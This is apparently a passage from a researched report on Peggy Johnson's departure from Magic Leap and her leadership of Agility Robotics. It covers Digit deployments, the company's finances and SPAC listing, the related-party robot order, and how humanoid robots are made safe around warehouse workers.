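On 25 October 2023 Magic Leap (2023) announced that Johnson was stepping down "after successfully transforming" the company into the leading enterprise AR platform. It credited her with stabilising the company and launching Magic Leap 2, and mentioned collaborations with Nvidia, AMD and Cisco, and licensing and manufacturing agreements with unnamed large technology companies. Johnson said she had accomplished much of what she set out to do and that it was time for someone else to lead the next period of growth.

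Her successor, Ross Rosenberg, took over on 1 November. He had worked on Bain Capital's software investments and at the industrial companies Danaher and Belden, as well as the solar-panel maker First Solar. Johnson joined Agility Robotics the following March. There is no public evidence that the board forced her out.

The company's claim is partly true. Magic Leap had survived, released a better headset and reorganised itself around business customers. But it still needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year from its owner, so its financial turnaround was far from complete. Even in the announcement, Magic Leap said it was still moving toward wider commercial adoption. Without sales figures from either Magic Leap or Microsoft, outsiders had no good way to check that it was the market leader.

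Rosenberg also faced new competition. Road to VR's *Magic Leap Shakes up Leadership with New CEO* pointed to the growing number of "passthrough" headsets, which show the wearer live camera video of the room on an ordinary screen instead of using transparent lenses.

### From headsets to parts

In May 2024 Magic Leap formed a partnership with Google (Reuters, *Google, augmented reality startup Magic Leap strike partnership deal*, 2024). In July it laid off its entire sales and marketing division, about 75 people. The Verge's sources said the new plan was to supply components to other headset makers. Magic Leap told UploadVR (2024) that its developer-support and care teams would continue to support customers.

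These layoffs are the strongest evidence against Johnson's strategy since she left. They came less than two years after Magic Leap 2 went on sale, and if demand from businesses had been strong, the company would hardly have laid off everyone who sold to them.

Microsoft's experience suggests that the market was much of the problem. Microsoft discontinued HoloLens 2 without a replacement, according to 9to5Mac's *Microsoft discontinues HoloLens 2 with no plans to introduce a replacement*. *HoloLens 2's Exit Exposes a Hardware Problem for Medical AR* (Williams, 2026) reports that production stopped in December 2024 and that several medical AR products still referred publicly to the device in August 2026. Microsoft had far more money than Magic Leap and long experience selling to companies, yet it gave up too. Some businesses did want AR headsets, as Johnson had predicted, but apparently not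 enough of them to pay for the next generation. Microsoft's exit might have helped Magic Leap if Magic Leap had not already dismissed its sales team.

The partnership with Google became more important. In October 2025, Magic Leap presented a prototype of AR glasses at an investment conference in Riyadh (Magic Leap, 2025). According to heise online's *AI Glasses with Display*, the glasses were a reference design for Google's Android XR operating system, which other manufacturers could use as a model, and the two companies extended their partnership by three years. Magic Leap also arranged for the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron to produce components for AR glasses.

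Johnson deserves a little credit for this direction, since she was interested in licensing by 2021 and the company had signed some agreements by the time she left. But she wanted licensing to support a business selling headsets to companies. Under Rosenberg, licensing replaced that business, and the glasses are meant for consumers, a market she had postponed entering.

Magic Leap stopped selling Magic Leap 2 directly on 31 March 2026, though authorised resellers can deliver it until the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Magic Leap Layoffs*). Magic Leap will support existing headsets until 31 December 2027. In a July 2026 statement carried by LEDinside (*Magic Leap Accelerates the Future of AI Display Glasses with Waveguide Expertise*), it announced that it was moving from building its own devices to supplying waveguides and helping other companies develop glasses. It then gave notice of 193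 job cuts at its Florida headquarters and 76 in California.

The 2026 layoffs are little guide to Johnson's decisions, because they followed from a plan that her successor adopted. The end of support for the original headset in December 2024 does not reflect on her strategy either, since that product came from Abovitz's time. By September 2026 Rosenberg had also left as chief executive, although he remained on the board. Magic Leap promoted Scott Carden, its head of display engineering and manufacturing, to chief operating officer and was looking for a new chief executive (Magic Leap, 2026).

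## What has she done at Agility Robotics, and what does she say about robots working near people?

### A robot with its first jobs

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that lifts plastic bins (totes) and carries them short distances inside warehouses and factories. Jonathan Hurst, Damion Shelton and Mikhail Jones founded the company in 2015 out of an Oregon State University laboratory, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The company shortened its name to Agility in March 2026. Digit has birdlike legs and hands that resemble grippers or claws. Hurst told investors that the company had "never set out to build a machine that looks like a person", as O'Brien reported in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026).

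Johnson became chief executive of Agility Robotics on 4 March 2024, after a search that began the previous August. Shelton, who had run the company since its founding, became president and is now chairman. The company hired Johnson to increase sales, form partnerships, raise money and deliver robots at scale.

She had never worked in robotics, as Hinchliffe and Ajemian noted in *Why Magic Leap's ex-CEO took a job overseeing a humanoid robot* (2024), though she knew hardware from Qualcomm's phones and Magic Leap's headsets. She told them Agility attracted her partly because it had "product-market fit", meaning customers already wanted what it made. There was little evidence of this when she joined. Amazon had begun testing Digit in 2023 and the logistics company GXO had run a pilot late that year, but neither had yet signed a long contract.

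Two senior people from Magic Leap also joined Agility, according to its *Investor Relations* page. Daniel Diez, who had overseen the launch of Magic Leap 2, became chief business officer, and Ana Lang became head of legal affairs and personnel.

### Renting out robots

In June 2024, three months after Johnson arrived, GXO signed a multi-year contract for Digit under a "robots as a service" model. The customer pays a recurring fee for the robot and the software that manages it instead of buying the machine. This lowers the customer's risk, but Agility must pay to build each robot long before the fees cover the cost.

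At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, wheeled robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. Agility's Arc software coordinates the handover. By November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there, a figure GXO repeated in October 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) points out that neither GXO nor Agility has published how many totes a robot moves per hour.

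At a factory owned by Schaeffler, the German parts maker, Digit takes about a minute to carry a basket from a press to a conveyor. By a rough comparison, one robot working at that pace would need about 1,700 hours to move 100,000 totes, or about ten months of eight-hour working days. Agility counts more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers' sites. Either most of those hours came from sites other than GXO's, or Digit spent much of its time at GXO waiting or working more slowly.

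The customers Agility has named are large companies, but they use few of its robots. Most of the figures below come from Nexithon Technologies, and the information on the AGCO pilot comes from Rojas (2026), *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*.

| Customer | Robots and status |
|---|---|
| GXO | 3 in Georgia; sites in North Carolina and Tennessee to follow in early 2027 |
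| Schaeffler | 3 in its American plants by its own count, 8 by Agility's |
| Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada | 7 under contract, with deployment of 3 under way in April 2026 |
| Mercado Libre | Agreement in place, no published number |
| Amazon | Tests from 2023, no published number |
| AGCO | Pilot planned for 2027 at a farm-machinery plant in Kansas |

Even on the higher figures, the first three customers account for only 18 robots. Schaeffler has said it plans to use hundreds by 2030.

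Sources differ on how far Agility has deployed Digit commercially. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg article, reported that Agility operates in nine customer facilities. Nexithon Technologies calls them "committed" facilities, which could include some where Digit has not started work. Agility advertises "proven, active commercial deployments", but the trade journalist Demaitre (2026) wrote in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* that Digit was in commercial trials.

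GXO's decision to add two sites is the best sign that Digit is useful, which is why Koetsier (2026) reported it in *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More*. But GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. In November 2026, GXO also signed a letter of intent with Agility's competitor Apptronik for up to 1,000 robots over four years.

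### How much money did Agility raise?

The Information's *Humanoid Robotics Startup Agility is Raising $400 Million* reported on a funding round in 2025, but Agility probably raised less than $400 million in it. The Bloomberg article in Claims Journal put the company's total funding by September 2026 at $500 million. Agility had announced a $150 million round in 2022, which leaves at most $350 million for all its other rounds. If the total also includes a separate $100 million round that Agility closed after announcing its merger, the 2025 round raised at most $250 million.

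The company needed the money. A Chinese report on its filing with the American securities regulator, 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), gives these results for 2025:

- Revenue was $1.78 million, up from $310,000 in 2024. About 64 percent came from related parties, meaning companies with ownership or other close ties to Agility.
- The cost of providing the robots and services was $4.47 million, two and a half times the revenue.
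- Research and development cost $91.6 million, and sales and administration $45.8 million.
- The net loss was $138 million.

Agility had $103 million in cash after the 2025 round, which would cover less than nine months of losses at that rate. Its management warned in the filing that, without the merger, the company could not be certain of staying in business for another year.

Johnson's solution was to merge Agility with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, a shell company that sells shares to the public, puts the money in a trust and looks for a private business to merge with. The private business then takes over the shell's place on the stock exchange. Before the merger, the shell's shareholders can redeem their shares for money from the trust, even if they vote for the deal.

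The shell company was Churchill Capital Corp XI, whose sponsor, Michael Klein, had taken the electric carmaker Lucid public in the same way, according to Quartz (2026). Most of Agility's better-funded competitors had avoided this route, according to The Next Web's *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (2026). The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion before counting the new money. The expected figures below are from Agility's later announcement, carried by 01net, that it had submitted draft merger papers to the regulator, and the final figures are from Rojas.

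| Source of money | Expected, with no redemptions | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill's trust | $421 million | $164 million |
| Private share sale led by Foxconn, at $10 a share | $201 million | $201 million |
| Separate funding round | | $100 million |
| Total before expenses | $622 million | $465 million |

Shareholders therefore redeemed about $257 million, or 61 percent of the trust. The deal itself brought in $365 million, 59 percent of the expected sum. The separate round raised the total to $465 million, which made the shortfall look smaller. That total would cover about three years of losses at the 2025 rate, though spending will presumably rise as Agility builds more robots.

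More than 84 percent of the votes cast on 2 November were for the merger, which closed two days later. Agility began trading on Nasdaq on 5 November under the symbol AGLT. Rojas gives the opening price as $11.26. Nexithon Technologies reports that the shares closed that day at $11.51, up 2.2 percent, which implies that Churchill's shares had also closed at $11.26 the day before. Investors who had redeemed their shares at around $10 would have done better to keep them.

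The listing made Agility the first American public company devoted entirely to humanoid robots. The Chinese robot maker Unitree had listed in Shanghai in August. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, and it sold no robots in that period.

### The $300 million order

Agility says it has more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, the model it unveiled on 15 September 2026. Press reports often put this figure next to a list of customers such as Toyota and GXO, which gives the impression that several companies placed the orders. Deutscher did this in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (2026).

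According to Nexithon Technologies' reading of the filing, the whole figure comes from one customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots. The customer, which Agility has not named, is a related party. The order depends on Agility meeting milestones and delivering particular features, so "committed" makes it sound firmer than it is. At the time of the listing, Agility had built about ten Digit 5s.

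The contract also gives the customer warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares. 智东西 reports 453 warrants per robot, or 453,000 in all, if the customer orders at least 1,000 robots. The customer would gain from a rise in the share price as well as from the robots' work, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company with no stake in Agility. But the warrants take effect only as the robots go into use, not when the contract is signed.

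The order works out at $300,000 per robot, or $100,000 a year. Management used the same rate in an example for investors, in which one robot brought in $500,000 over five years. Whether a customer saves money at that price depends mostly on how many hours the robot works. It costs $50 an hour if it works eight hours a day for 250 days a year, but less than $14 an hour if it works 20 hours a day, every day of the year.

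Agility designed Digit 5 to work a longer day. Its battery lasts 90 minutes and recharges in nine, according to the Bloomberg article, so the robot could in principle work nearly 22 hours a day. Deutscher's "20-hour battery life" is probably a misreading of this daily total. Digit 5 can also carry 50 pounds, compared with about 35 for Digit 4. These are the company's specifications, and no customer has yet published results that test them.

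### Warehouses before homes

Johnson has put business customers first with robots, as she did with headsets at Magic Leap. "It's not trying to fold clothes or cook dinner inside of a house," she said of Digit in 2024. Warehouses are much easier for robots than homes because the floor is flat, the bins are alike and the employer decides who may walk where. Diez told Bloomberg that robots would reach homes by working in industry first.

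She presents Digit as a way to fill jobs that people avoid. In 2024 she said warehouse logistics had a million unfilled jobs, a figure Agility attributed to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. On the call announcing the merger in June 2026, she said companies were bringing production back to the United States while older workers retired, with "younger generations just not opting for these types of menial jobs".

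Sceptics of such shortages reply that a warehouse that can't find workers at one wage may find them at a higher one, and that an employer willing to pay $100,000 a year for a robot could offer some of that money to a person. Vacancies are also a poor measure of jobs that nobody wants, because warehouses with high staff turnover always have some, even if they fill each one within weeks.

Johnson answers that the work is repetitive, dirty and likely to cause injuries. Higher pay might attract more people to it, but they would still get hurt. This is a good argument for automating some jobs whether or not there is a labor shortage, though it is less comforting to workers who want to keep those jobs. So few Digit robots are at work that they can hardly have affected employment yet, so their deployments don't settle the question.

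### Why Digit works behind a barrier

Until now Digit has worked behind barriers such as plexiglass walls. Factories have long fenced off industrial robots because a fast, heavy arm can hit someone. If a person gets too close to an arm bolted to the floor, cutting the power usually makes it safe.

A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright. If a shutdown cuts its power while it is standing, it can fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article written by a supplier, explains this problem. Digit weighs about 143 pounds and may be carrying a full bin.

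Agility's first answer was a slower kind of emergency stop, called a category 1 stop. When someone presses the button, the robot comes to rest without falling before its motors lose power (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists other additions, including a dedicated safety controller and a protected communications link.

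This works only if the robot can still control its legs during the stop. A barrier deals with that risk by keeping people out of reach, but it takes up a lot of space. Diez said nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed a 10-by-20 enclosure. Assuming he meant feet, the enclosures alone would cover 30,000 square feet.

Another option is to let the robot roam and make it stop whenever a person comes near. Tech Briefs quotes the objection that a humanoid is valuable because it can touch things, and that touching things is difficult if its safety depends on never touching anything. A robot in a busy aisle would also stand still for much of the day.

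### What Digit 5 is meant to change

Johnson has made safety around people the main condition for selling robots in large numbers. Late in 2025 she admitted that safety was "not maybe quite as sexy" as other parts of robotics, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. In a statement published by Controls Drives Automation, she called responsible automation "a nonnegotiable requirement" for bringing humanoids into industry.

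Agility aims to build robots that can share a space with people without a barrier between them, which it calls cooperative safety. According to an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the robot first has to recognise that the thing in front of it is a person and not a pillar, then shut down enough of itself that it can't hurt them. Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI software to detect people, and it stops or sits down to avoid hurting them. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

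Tangermann (2026) made fun of the result in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describing a robot that cowers and drops to its knees when someone comes around the corner. The behavior looks odd, but it is a sensible response to the problem of falling, because a robot already on its knees has a much shorter distance to fall if it loses power.

A more serious doubt, which the Bloomberg article noted, is that humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar robots on wheels, and more dangerous near people. Agility argues that legs let Digit into narrow aisles and other small spaces that wheeled robots can't reach. Another is that the whole method depends on the robot noticing a person in time, including one partly hidden behind a shelf. On this, the company told McKinsey that cooperative safety was a hard problem but that "we have solved it".

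No outside body has yet confirmed this. Agility plans to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity in an Nvidia inspection laboratory before it seeks final certification from a third party. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, does not cover the dangers particular to humanoids. Agility proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance. Agility's Kevin Reese is project leader in the American group working on it, alongside a representative of its competitor Boston Dynamics. Both companies know the machines well, but they also have an interest in rules that their products can meet. The standard was still in development when Tech Briefs described it.

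The schedule has slipped. In late 2025 Agility was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027. It now plans to give selected customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to put it on general sale at the end of that year. GXO's two new sites will start with Digit 4, which needs barriers. Johnson is due to appear at CES, the technology trade fair in Las Vegas, on 7 January 2027.
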